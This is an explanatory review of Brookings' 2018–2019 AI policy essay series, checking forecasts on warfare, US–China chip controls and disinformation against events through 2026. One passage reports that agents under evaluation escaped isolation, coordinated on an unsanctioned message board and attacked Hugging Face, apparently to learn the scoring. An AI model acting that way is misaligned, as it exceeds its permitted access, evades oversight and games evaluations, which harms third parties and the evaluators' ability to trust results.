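# Brookings' "A Blueprint for the Future of AI" (2018–2019): what its essays foresaw and how the forecasts have fared

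## What the series was and what it meant by AI

"A Blueprint for the Future of AI" was a series of policy essays published in 2018 and 2019 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Brookings scholars wrote about how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the policy fields they already worked on, such as schooling, war, trade and lending. The series page, Brookings' *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018), mentions subjects as varied as the algorithms that assign children to schools and the regional effects of automation.

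John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, explained the series' purpose in an introduction that the research blog beSpacific reprinted. He expected AI, robotics and other new technologies to affect work, security and politics, and wanted society to think early about how to gain the benefits while limiting the risks. He thought researchers could help by warning policymakers of what was coming, so each paper was to identify new challenges in its field and suggest possible policy solutions.

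An author who has to end with recommendations has some reason to focus a forecast on problems that a government can address. Many of the essays end with a list of tasks for Congress, federal agencies or companies.

### The essays

An essay belongs to the series if an editor's note on its Brookings page names the series. This rule excludes a related paper and a related series. *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018) covered many of the same topics in April 2018, before the series began. *AI Governance* was a separate Brookings series under Darrell West, the vice president in charge of the institution's governance program.

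The earliest essays, from October 2018, included two primers, West's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* and Chris Meserole's *What is Machine Learning?*, and Elizabeth Mann Levesque's *The role of AI in education and the changing U.S. workforce*. Before the end of the year Brookings added Cohen and Kharas's *Using big data and artificial intelligence to accelerate global development*, Alina Polyakova's *Weapons of the weak*, Michael O'Hanlon's *The role of AI in future warfare*, Joshua Meltzer's *The impact of artificial intelligence on international trade* and an essay by Elaine Kamarck on disinformation.

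Essays by Ryan Hass and Zach Balin on China and by David Victor on energy followed early in 2019, as did Allen's *Why we need to rethink education in the artificial intelligence age* and Mark Muro's *Countering the geographical impacts of automation*. Fortune (2019) reported Muro's essay as a warning that AI would widen the gap between coastal cities and the heartland. The series also included *The opportunities and risks of K-12 student placement algorithms*, *Credit denial in the age of AI*, Adie Tomer's *Artificial Intelligence in America's Digital City* (2019) and an essay on AI and national security strategy. The table gives the main claim of fifteen of the essays.

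| Essay | Date | Subject | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | October 2018 | Definition of AI | AI systems show intentionality, intelligence and adaptability, and pose little danger if they fit human values |
| Meserole | October 2018 | Machine learning | Learning from data accounts for both the successes and the limits of current AI |
| Levesque | October 2018 | Education and jobs | Automation will reshape work, so schools must keep students competitive |
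| Cohen and Kharas | November 2018 | Global development | Satellite and phone data, with machine learning, can speed up policy |
| Polyakova | Late 2018 | Russian disinformation | AI offers a weaker Russia a cheap weapon against stronger states |
| Kamarck | Late 2018 | Elections | AI will make foreign disinformation harder to spot |
| O'Hanlon | Late 2018 | War | AI could change the battlefield by 2040 |
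| Meltzer | Late 2018 | Trade | AI lowers some barriers to trade, and trade rules can help AI develop |
| Hass and Balin | Early 2019 | US–China relations | Competition over AI will strain relations that both governments need to manage |
| Victor | Early 2019 | Energy and climate | AI can cheapen fossil fuels as well as clean energy |
| Allen | Early 2019 | Education and national power | Talent, data, algorithms and computing power will decide a technology race |
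| Muro | February 2019 | Geography of automation | Low-wage work and the Heartland are most exposed |
| Student placement | 2019 | School assignment | Matching algorithms can make assignment fairer, depending on how people respond |
| Credit denial | 2019 | Lending | AI may widen access to credit or hide discrimination |
| Tomer | July 2019 | City management | AI helps a city only after its leaders settle their goals |

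### How the primers explained the technology

West built a definition from three qualities. Intentionality means that people design the software to reach decisions, often from live data: the computer in a driverless car combines readings from its sensors and decides whether to brake. Intelligence means finding patterns in data and applying them to a practical problem. Adaptability means adjusting as conditions change, as when one car's experience of a pothole passes to every similar car. The definition is a loose one. West also counts building controls that turn the heating down when a room is empty, and on that reading a good deal of ordinary automation is AI. (The primer also credits IBM's Watson with beating people at chess. That was Deep Blue; Watson won a television quiz.)

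Meserole explained more exactly how machine learning differs from early AI research, which mostly tried to teach computers to reason with abstract rules. Machine learning starts from the idea that much of what people call intelligence consists of estimating probabilities, such as how likely it is that a face is familiar or that a route is the fastest. A computer with enough data can learn to make such estimates without a programmer writing out the rules.

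The usual tool is a deep neural network, a stack of layers that each contain thousands of small computing units called neurons. Meserole's example is a network that detects faces. Units in the first layer might respond to a line or a curve. Those in the second respond to combinations of lines and curves, such as a corner or a circle, and those in the third to something like a dark circle inside a white one, as in an eye. The last layer checks for two eyes and a nose, and the network turns the result into a probability that the picture contains a face. The researcher supplies images and chooses a few settings, such as the number of layers, but doesn't specify what each unit should detect. The algorithm starts with a guess for each unit, measures how well the guess worked, adjusts it and repeats.

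Reinforcement learning, the other technique in the primer, works by trial and error. For example, a robotic arm gets a reward when it picks up an object and a penalty when it drops it, and over many attempts it learns which methods succeed. OpenAI used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train a robotic hand to turn a cube and to train a system to play the video game Dota 2.

Meserole traced AI's limits to how machine learning works. A network that learns only from its training data will reproduce the biases in that data and do badly on cases the data lacks. People can fool it too, perhaps with just a few stickers on a stop sign. Reinforcement learning is also limited because a human has to define success first. Whether American foreign policy should favor security or economic development is a moral and political question that Meserole thought no AI would ever be able to settle.

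### What counted as AI in practice

Cohen and Kharas offer the clearest example of machine learning applied to a policy problem. Poor countries often lack the household surveys that would show where poverty is. Between 2000 and 2010, 39 of the 59 African countries in one count conducted fewer than two. Cohen and Kharas describe how a Stanford team led by Neal Jean filled such gaps in five countries, including Nigeria and Rwanda. The researchers started with a network already trained on a large collection of labeled photographs to recognize ordinary objects. They trained it further to predict from daytime satellite images how bright each place is at night, a rough sign of economic activity. They then used a statistical regression to link the daytime features the network had identified to the existing household surveys. The resulting formula could estimate consumption and wealth in places no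 surveyor had visited, and it did better than night lights or phone records alone.

From this, Cohen and Kharas predicted that officials who see results as they happen could correct a project while it is running, instead of waiting years for an evaluation, as is usual. Published tests support the technical half of the argument, but there is less evidence for the half about government. Cohen and Kharas concede that policymakers had not yet built such feedback into their projects, that phone companies guard their data, and that many of the countries with the greatest need lack trained staff. They are also inconsistent about whether satellite archives had already been used to find illegal mines in Ghana, writing in the body of the essay that the archives "could help" and in the conclusion that policymakers "have used" them.

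The essay on student placement concerns a much older kind of algorithm. Several American cities ask families to rank the schools they want, up to eight in Camden, New Jersey, and up to 12 in Denver. Schools have priorities too, often for the brothers and sisters of current pupils, and lottery numbers break the ties. A procedure called deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, then does the matching:

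1. The algorithm tries to place every child in his or her first-choice school.
2. A school with too many applicants tentatively keeps those who stand highest in its order of priority and turns the others away.
3. A child whom one school has turned away gets full consideration at the next school on the list, and may displace a child who had ranked that school first.
4. The rounds continue until the algorithm has considered every relevant request, and only then do the placements become final.

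A school's order of priority doesn't depend on how high a family ranked the school. A family therefore loses nothing by putting a long shot first, and does best by ranking schools in its true order of preference. Families don't always believe this, and those who try to outwit the system can end up with a worse school.

The procedure does not learn from data, so by Meserole's account it is not machine learning. Yet West, too, used school enrollment as an example of AI. The series applied the term to almost any software that helps to make a decision about people, which has some merit for policy purposes because the disputes are much the same. The placement essay reports that about half of applicants did not get their first choice in the first year of Chicago's system. It also reports that wealthier parents lobbied for rules that favor their own neighborhoods, and that two heads of the Washington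 school system left amid controversy over favoritism in placements. It recommends that cities state their goals and publish the code, but warns that no algorithm can create more good schools.

Federal law requires American lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. *Credit denial in the age of AI* cites research in which five trivial facts about online shoppers, including the type of computer they used and the time of day, predicted repayment better than a conventional credit score. A lender that used such facts would have to cite them when refusing a loan, even though each correlates with race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Some learning systems also don't produce reasons that a lender could give an applicant.

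### Narrow AI, general AI and the view from 2026

All of these are cases of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Meltzer distinguished narrow from general AI most clearly, giving translation services, chatbots and autonomous vehicles as examples of the former. General AI would learn from experience as broadly as humans do and outperform them at every task. Meltzer acknowledged that it would raise the problem of aligning its goals with human ones "to prevent catastrophic outcomes", but placed it in "the distant future". The rest of the essay deals with narrow AI.

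West found "little risk of AI going rogue" as long as systems conform to important human values. The claim depends entirely on that condition. To meet it, West proposed company ethicists, codes of conduct, review boards and audit trails, which are ways of supervising developers. The primer leaves open how a developer could make a system hold the intended values or check that it did.

Meserole gives the fullest defense of setting general AI aside. He argues that a network can learn that the words "king" and "queen" are statistically related without any idea of royalty, so there is probably a ceiling on how intelligent such systems can become, though he leaves open how much of human intelligence statistics might approximate. He also argues that, whether or not that ceiling exists, the existing algorithms would be enough to transform economies and politics even if all research stopped in 2018,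 so policymakers "need not wring their hands just yet" about anything smarter.

This was a reasonable point about workload but a weaker argument for waiting, because laws and technical safeguards take years to develop, and a government that starts when the smarter systems arrive will be late.

The technical part has aged badly. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of efficient computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with AI. The models behind these results are deep neural networks, much larger descendants of the ones in the primer.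 If they have a limit, it is far higher than a reader in 2018 would have expected.

None of this is general AI by Meltzer's definition, which requires superiority at everything. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks they received in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing the code that serves models to users. But the two categories no longer fit today's systems. A single model now translates, chats, writes software and proves theorems, which makes it too broad to count as narrow AI and too uneven to count as general AI.

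The problem that Meltzer associated with general AI has also appeared before general AI exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Meserole recognized that a person must define success for a machine of this kind, but the primer does not cover the possibility that the machine might focus more on the scoring than on the task.

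The essays that defined the series' terms all set general AI aside, and a policymaker who relied on them would have had little warning that goals could become a practical problem so soon. It would be unfair to expect a trade economist in 2018 to have foreseen this.

### How to judge the forecasts

The narrow-AI assumption failed mainly on timing. Other forecasts can fail on mechanism, direction or actor, so it helps to judge the four separately. The mechanism is the route by which a change was expected to come about, and the actor is the state, company or group expected to bring it about. Polyakova, for instance, expected Russia to use commercially available AI tools for disinformation. If convincing fakes had spread widely but come mostly from domestic campaigns, the forecast would have been right about the mechanism and wrong about the actor.

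The timing of the forecasts is the hardest part to check, because few authors gave specific dates. Levesque wrote of the "near future" and Muro of the next few decades. Tomer was a rare exception, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would be a critical feature of 30 percent of smart-city applications by 2020, up from 5 percent a few years earlier.

Many of the warnings also depend on what governments do. West wrote that without adequate safeguards an AI utopia could quickly become a dystopia. If no dystopia followed even without safeguards, that would count against his warning, but if governments had adopted them, the warning may have been sound and may even have helped. In practice countries adopt some safeguards, late and incompletely, so the warning can't be judged until someone can show what those safeguards changed.

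O'Hanlon's essay on war is hard to assess for a different reason. It imagines a crisis sometime between 2018 and 2040 to illustrate what AI might do on a battlefield. As of December 2026, that period has fourteen years left, so the lack of such a crisis doesn't count against the essay. But wars since 2018 can already show whether the weapons in the scenario work as O'Hanlon supposed.

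## War and the rivalry between the United States and China

### A village in the Baltics

In his Brookings essay, O'Hanlon imagines a war that begins sometime before 2040, when Russian soldiers posing as local defenders seize a farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia, supposedly to protect the Russian speakers there. Both countries belong to NATO, so the United States has promised to defend them. In this scenario, Russia hopes the allies will quarrel over whether a village is worth a great-power war.

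O'Hanlon thought that if they chose to fight for it, NATO might have to send a force on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War, much of it by ship. Russia could already try to stop the ships with cyberattacks, missiles or even nuclear weapons. By 2040 it might also have underwater drones, miniature submarines carrying sensors and explosives. NATO would have to search for hundreds or thousands of them, compared with the couple of dozen Russian submarines it might have to find today.

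A navy normally gets through a minefield by clearing a narrow channel. This is slow even when the mines stay put. O'Hanlon cites an estimate by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge that clearing the Persian Gulf after Iran had mined it would take a month or more. Mines that can swim and communicate could move back into the channel, which is why O'Hanlon calls such a minefield "self-healing". Jamming the drones' communications might not help much. Russia could lay more drones than it needed and program each one to change position occasionally, so that some gaps would close by chance even if the drones had no data on where the gaps were. The drones could also navigate by following the seabed, so they would not need satellites.

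Air bases would have a similar problem with swarms of small quadcopters. Each could carry several kilograms of explosives, enough to destroy a modern jet if detonated in the right place. Lasers might protect an airfield at close range, but a laser's power falls off with the square of the distance, so a swarm could wait farther out and hit aircraft as they came and went. Railways, bridges and supply depots are too spread out for lasers to cover. O'Hanlon also imagined special forces slipping into NATO territory and placing drones there to attack trains and convoys.

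He still expected NATO to win a non-nuclear war, but he thought American forces could no longer assume they would cross an ocean unharmed. Landing in France or Germany instead and then driving east would take longer, and the delay might make Russia doubt that NATO would come at all.

### The Riga estimate

O'Hanlon estimated how many underwater drones Russia would need to close the port of Riga, Latvia. He gave most of the steps but left out the number of lines of drones and the price per drone. The table fills in both with the simplest values that fit his totals.

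| Step | Figure | Given or reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the approach to Riga | About 40 miles | Given |
| Distance between drones | 1 mile, from a possible 1 to 5 | Given |
| Drones in one line | 40 | Given |
| Number of lines | 3 | Reconstructed; O'Hanlon wrote "multiple" |
| Drones before losses | 120 | Reconstructed |
| Allowance for losses and breakdowns | 2 to 4 times | Given |
| Total | 240 to 480 | Reconstructed; O'Hanlon gave 200 to 500 |
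| Price of a drone | About $1 million | Reconstructed from a total of "several hundred million dollars" |

The one-mile spacing is tighter than full coverage requires. O'Hanlon assumed a weapon like the American Mark 48 torpedo, which can typically lock on to a target 4,000 yards (about 2.3 miles) away. Nine drones spaced 4.5 miles apart would therefore cover the whole approach. With drones one mile apart, a ship crossing the line comes within reach of four or five at once, so several can fire at it.

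The price is the weaker part of the estimate. The essay compares the drones only to drug smugglers' semi-submersible boats, which could carry 10 tons and cost less than $1 million. Those boats often had crews and carried no weapons, and a Mark 48 torpedo alone costs several million dollars. But even at $5 million each, 500 drones would cost $2.5 billion, which Russia could afford. Endurance is a harder problem. O'Hanlon judged that existing batteries could get a drone from Kaliningrad, Russia's Baltic exclave, to Riga, but he gave no figure for how long it could then wait there and keep changing position.

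### What Ukraine has done with drones

Ukraine has been attacking the Russian navy with explosive drone boats since 2022. By October 2025, when it unveiled an upgraded model, it had used them against shipping and infrastructure in the Black Sea (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025, *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*). *With no huge fleet of its own* (Mukhina, 2026) cites the analyst Andrii Klymenko as saying that in November 2026 the campaign stretched from the Gulf of Finland to Libya.

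The attack in Libya is a rough check on O'Hanlon's allowance for losses. Sea drones sank the *Merkury*, an 1,800-ton Russian corvette commissioned in 2023, while it was docked in Benghazi. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea*, cite an Associated Press account that two drones hit the ship and defenders destroyed at least four others. That is at least three drones for each hit, in line with O'Hanlon's multiple of two to four. This is only one attack, though, and people on shore can see and shoot at a surface drone much more easily than an underwater one.

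The fighting has also reached the Baltic, where O'Hanlon set his scenario. On November 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit a Russian missile ship in the Gulf of Finland, killing and injuring crew members and knocking out its propulsion, according to Militarnyi's *Propulsion Lost, Casualties Reported* (2026). Later that month, drones attacked the Baltic Fleet's base at Baltiysk, in the Kaliningrad region, for the first time, according to Militarnyi's *Drones Strike Russian Baltic Fleet Base in Kaliningrad Region for First Time* (2026). In O'Hanlon's scenario, Russia released its underwater drones from Kaliningrad, and one countermeasure he considered was for NATO to destroy them before they left. That countermeasure now looks more practical than it did in 2018.

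Underwater drones have a much shorter record. On December 15, 2025, Ukraine said that its "Sub Sea Baby" drones had disabled a Russian submarine at Novorossiysk, where Russia had moved ships to keep them out of reach. Russia denied any damage, according to Marine Technology News' *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage* (2025). British defense intelligence thought the submarine had probably suffered significant damage and could not sail, noting that it was still in port three days later, after other Russian vessels had dispersed, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK intelligence analyses Ukrainian strike on Russian submarine in Novorossiysk* (2025). Satellite images in TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine's Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* show a damaged pier but no emergency work to keep the submarine afloat. A drone clearly reached the harbor, but the damage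 to the submarine is uncertain.

O'Hanlon's scenario of an attack on air bases has come closest to happening. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched what it said were 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia and struck several bomber bases. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed. Even the lower figure is a heavy loss to such cheap weapons. Ukraine hid the drones near their targets in advance, much as O'Hanlon expected Russian special forces to do.

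Much less of this was autonomous than O'Hanlon imagined. As far as is publicly known, people steer most of Ukraine's sea drones remotely. The security service said that pilots and software shared control of the drones that attacked the bomber bases, and that some drones continued along a planned route by themselves after losing their signal. An underwater drone has to do more on its own because radio barely penetrates seawater, but a submarine tied up at a known pier is easy to find. O'Hanlon's drones would have to tell a troop transport from a fishing boat and keep their lines intact for weeks, and nothing reported from the war so far resembles that.

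Weapons may still become autonomous first at sea. In the Brookings essay on national security strategy, a former Pentagon official predicted that governments would hand more decisions to machines when speed matters or when a weapon can't contact a human. For example, the official expected governments to accept a weapon that hunts for ships during a war in the Taiwan Strait more easily than a machine that chooses whom to kill in Pakistan.

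O'Hanlon was right about how drones could threaten ships and aircraft, and early results came well before 2040, but he was wrong about who would use them this way. Russia had the stronger navy and air force in this war, and Ukraine used cheap drones to make them vulnerable. If the same holds in the Baltic, drones could help Estonia and Latvia keep Russian ships in port as much as they help Russia keep NATO out.

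Russia is catching up, however. StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026) lists new surface and underwater drones, along with attack boats that still need an operator. Drones also now fight each other, as O'Hanlon expected. The Ukrainian navy told Zoria (*The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud*, 2026) that a Ukrainian drone boat of the type that sank the *Izumrud* in July 2026 has beaten a second Russian uncrewed boat.

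O'Hanlon returned to the subject in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a 2025 collection of short essays. He still expected robotic swarms, but gave as much space to using AI to sort intelligence and to assign interceptors when thousands of missiles arrive at once. AI's main military use may be in command posts, where it is harder to observe than in weapons.

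### Why Hass and Balin rejected the race

O'Hanlon thought China would be a harder opponent than Russia, because in the Pacific the United States and its allies would probably lack NATO's strategic depth and its huge advantage in resources. In *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, Hass and Balin asked how the two powers could avoid such a war. They began with how Americans described the contest. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 had alarmed Washington, where officials talked about an arms race and a new Cold War.

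Hass and Balin thought this was a bad description of AI's effects. In their view, both countries were pulling away from the rest of the world, with researchers, capital and data that no other country could match. They cited a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that the two would receive 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion that AI was expected to add to the world economy by 2030. They thought neither could dominate the other, at least in peacetime. If each treated every gain by the other as its own loss, they would have no reason to coordinate or learn from each other on shared problems such as health care for aging populations.

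Hass and Balin also opposed decoupling, the deliberate separation of the two countries' technology sectors and supply chains. American and Chinese engineers wrote papers together, and investors from both countries funded the same companies. Hass and Balin argued that cutting these ties would slow research, raise prices for American consumers and help Chinese competitors. They did want to guard a few important technologies closely, a policy they called "small yard, high fence", borrowing the phrase from former defense secretary Robert Gates.

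Their four recommendations follow from this:

- The two governments should reassure each other by agreeing to manage competition and to cooperate where both would benefit.
- Americans should keep China's progress in perspective, since its plan to overtake them was "more ambition than achievement".
- The United States should build on its own strengths in education, immigration and investment.
- It should also work with allies, both on defense technology and on export controls for goods with military uses.

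The essays in the series disagreed on this. Allen's Brookings essay on education also described a race, and warned that coming second could lead to "national strategic subservience". Neither country has become subservient after seven years of competition, and so far events fit Hass and Balin's picture of two leaders better. The strongest models of late 2026 are American, but the best models anyone can download are Chinese and only some months behind.

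### The security dilemma

Hass and Balin worried most that, as weapons gained autonomy, a military clash in a place like the South China Sea could escalate faster than people could intervene, especially if the weapons improved sooner than the rules for keeping humans involved. They also thought AI would worsen a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe and both arm further.

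*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018), published on the law and national security website Lawfare and not part of the Brookings series, explains why AI might worsen the security dilemma. A state that doesn't know what its rival intends or can do will arm as a precaution, and the rival may take this as a threat. New weapons add to the uncertainty. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what tanks and aircraft could do, but nobody was sure how an army would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, each side feared that the other's missiles would be more powerful. AI creates both kinds of doubt, because militaries can build it into almost any weapon and nobody can forecast its long-term progress.

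Meserole suggested war games and public demonstrations of new weapons to reduce the first kind of doubt. For the second, he compared three policies. Open trade in commercial AI, with joint monitoring of military uses, would reveal the most about each side's abilities but make each dependent on a rival it distrusts. Strict controls on everything would end that dependence, but at enormous cost, and would remove the market as a source of information about what the other side could build. He preferred a mixture of fairly free trade in AI applications, strict export limits on the hardware needed to produce them, and official channels for sharing information, which he called the "least worst option."

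The best evidence that such channels can work is a joint statement from November 2024, in which presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unofficial talks between experts helped prepare it. A few years earlier, R. David Edelman recalls in the Brookings collection, serious defense officials in Washington and Beijing suspected each other's governments of putting AI close to nuclear launch decisions. The statement offers much the kind of reassurance that Hass and Balin had recommended.

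The quoted words cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyze the warning data on which a president bases that decision. Patricia Kim, in the same collection, describes the statement more broadly, as a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement does not provide for inspections, and it leaves out the conventional weapons that Hass and Balin expected to drive a rapid escalation. No US–China battle has tested that expectation.

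### Computing power and the chip controls

Allen named computing power as one of four decisive resources, along with algorithms, talent and data, but he devoted most of his essay to talent. Hass and Balin's list of the two countries' advantages omits computing power, although they counted tighter restrictions on buying foreign technology among China's problems. The essay on national security strategy doesn't discuss chips. Meserole came closest by proposing to restrict hardware, but he meant quantum computers and chips modeled on the brain. The chips that mattered most were graphics processors, which AI researchers were already using in 2018.

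Since October 2022 the US government has made those processors the center of its policy on Chinese AI, but it has changed that policy several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, then loosened one of the main limits. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Previously, they presumed that such sales should be denied.

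In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been using American chips over the internet, in data centers outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers will divert them from those countries.

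The argument for the controls is that computing power is the easiest of Allen's four resources to withhold. Algorithms spread through published papers and talented people can move, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a government can stop a shipment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted "as large a lead as possible" in technologies he considered fundamental to national power. BIS (2026) defended the remote-access rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits that already applied to physical shipments. There is some evidence that those limits hurt. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

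Hass restated the opposing case in the Brookings collection, arguing that the controls had pushed China to become self-reliant faster and had used up a threat that might have helped deter an attack on Taiwan. He conceded that China had wanted self-reliance long before 2022. His colleague Melanie Sisson pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a highly capable model despite the restrictions. Elham Tabassi noted that Huawei had produced chips with about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100.

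DeepSeek's success shows that a good lab can succeed despite the controls, but it doesn't show how much more DeepSeek would have done with better chips. If Huawei's chips were an adequate substitute, Chinese labs would have had little reason to rent Nvidia's abroad. On balance, the controls seem to have delayed Chinese AI, though it has stayed close behind. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on what the United States does with the time.

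The damage that Hass and Balin expected at home is harder to find. American AI research has sped up since 2022, but this doesn't refute them, because they were arguing against a much broader separation than has happened. The harm from retaliation has been clearer. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended export restrictions to affiliates of companies it had already listed, and ten days later China announced worldwide controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The two governments then suspended both measures in a bargain that Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes. The "small yard" has meanwhile grown to cover data centers around the world.

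### Two technology spheres

Hass and Balin also warned that the world might split. Europe, the Americas and Australia would mostly adopt American technology and standards, while Asia, Africa and the Middle East adopted Chinese ones. They saw an early sign in the contest over 5G mobile networks, and thought that a split would limit both countries' companies to fewer markets. (They feared, too, that China would export its methods of surveillance.)

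The chip controls are pulling hardware in that direction, but AI models have moved between the two countries with little difficulty. American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The models are cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work. A company can run one on American chips in an American data center, so its model and its hardware no longer have to come from the same country.

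This may not last. Tabassi warned that building such models into a country's infrastructure could create lasting dependence and give their makers long-term influence, and the committee chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work. China is considering limits too. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, as AsiaOne (October 2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said that most AI would remain freely exportable. Still, both governments are now considering limits on software as well as hardware, whereas Meserole had hoped to restrict hardware while keeping trade in applications fairly free.

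That would do military as well as commercial harm. Anyone in Washington can download a Chinese open-weight model and measure what it can do, which removes some of the uncertainty that Meserole thought would drive an arms race. China can't do the same with the strongest American models, because their developers keep the weights secret and don't release some of the models at all.

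## Election interference and state surveillance

### A cheap weapon for a weak state

In her Brookings essay, *Weapons of the weak*, Polyakova concluded that Russia, unable to compete with the United States and China to build the best AI, would invent little of its own and instead adapt tools that companies already sold. Russia's economy was less than 2 percent of the world's, corruption and sanctions discouraged investors, and many skilled workers had left. The country reportedly spent about $12.5 million a year on AI research, while the Pentagon spent $7.4 billion on AI and related fields. Polyakova called Russia's approach AI-driven asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker state uses cheap AI against stronger ones, chiefly for disinformation.

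Polyakova's model was the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, ran fake social media accounts in the names of Americans. She put the known cost of the whole Russian operation at about $4 million. She estimated that about $3 million of that went to the agency's English-language work over two years. The Facebook ads cost only about $100,000. She wrote that the agency's content reached 125 million Americans on Facebook alone, so the whole operation cost about three cents for each of them.

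Polyakova expected three technologies to make the next campaign more powerful:

- Deepfakes would replace false articles and memes with false video and audio, which also work on people who can't read. On an encrypted app such as WhatsApp, outsiders would struggle to trace them.
- Chatbots that respond to emotion would win people's trust. They might get secrets out of an intelligence officer without anyone hacking an email account.
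- Advertisers' targeting tools would find the most receptive audience. A campaign could work out who was likely to vote in each congressional district, for example, and discourage the voters it didn't want.

Once all three worked together, she wrote, "the line between fact and fiction will cease to exist".

To prevent this, Polyakova wanted the United States to deter Russia. She proposed that the Pentagon's technology investment unit fund tools for spotting fakes, and that Congress order a review of which attacks would justify a response and what the government could do. Cabinet officials and intelligence agencies would then warn Russia of the consequences. But a threat only works if the victim can identify the attacker, which Polyakova expected to become harder. She also observed that sanctions had not changed Russia's behavior, and left it to the government to decide what might work better.

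### Kamarck's phone call

Elaine Kamarck, a political scientist and a member of the Democratic National Committee, examined the same threat from a campaign's perspective in Brookings' *Malevolent soft power, AI, and the threat to democracy*. The political scientist Joseph Nye had defined soft power as getting others to want what you want, and Kamarck argued that Russia used a malevolent form of it in 2016 by persuading Americans to stay home or waste their votes. One fake account, "Woke Blacks", told its followers they would be better off not voting at all.

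Campaigns at the time first identified wavering voters, then sent them a message. Kamarck imagined an AI voice that would do both in one phone call, asking what worried a voter and immediately giving the answer most likely to persuade them. If a voter doubted an accusation, the system would try a different one on the next voter. She compared this to high-frequency trading. She also worried about a fake video released 48 hours before an election, when the victim would have little time to respond, and about software that changed vote counts too subtly for anyone to notice.

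Kamarck thought police would be too slow, so she wanted the parties to enforce honesty themselves. They could withhold money from candidates who kept quiet about dirty tricks that helped them. To comply, a campaign would have to give up an advantage in its last days, when Kamarck thought such tricks would matter most.

### Did Russia lower Black turnout in 2016?

Kamarck cites a fall in Black turnout as part of her case that this kind of influence works. She compared Democratic votes in three counties with large Black populations, each in a state that Donald Trump narrowly won.

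| County | Obama, 2012 | Clinton, 2016 | Fall | Trump's margin in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne, Michigan | 595,846 | 519,444 | 76,402 | 10,704 |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 332,438 | 288,822 | 43,616 | 22,748 |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 588,806 | 584,025 | 4,781 | 44,292 |

Kamarck accepted that there were many causes, including that Hillary Clinton was neither Black nor as charismatic as Barack Obama. But Black turnout had risen in 2000 and 2004 with uncharismatic white candidates, so she considered Russia "a likely suspect".

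The numbers give little reason to suspect that a Russian campaign lowered Black turnout. Census Bureau surveys put Black turnout at about 60 percent in 2004, nearly 67 percent in 2012 and about 60 percent again in 2016. It returned to its level before Obama ran, as one would expect even without Russian interference. The table also counts Democratic voters of every race, so white voters who switched to Trump add to the fall. A national social media campaign should have affected Philadelphia too, where the Democratic vote fell by less than 1 percent. Kamarck suggested that Russia might have used polling data stolen from the Clinton campaign to pick its targets, but she had no evidence that it did. Wisconsin was also holding its first presidential election under a strict voter ID law, one of the obstacles to Black voting that she lists.

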